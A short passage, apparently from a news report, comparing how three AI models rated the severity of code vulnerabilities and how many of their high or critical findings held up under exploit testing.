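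The models also disagreed about code that all of them had examined, which incomplete searching can't explain. Mitchell describes one issue that GLM-5.3 rated critical, Mythos rated high and GPT-5.6 Sol dismissed as documented behaviour. Echo's validation rated it low. Smith reports that of the 55 findings the models rated high or critical, 31 kept a high rating after testing, 11 did less damage than claimed and 13 did not work at all. The tests relied on attack code written by GLM-5.3, one of the three models compared.
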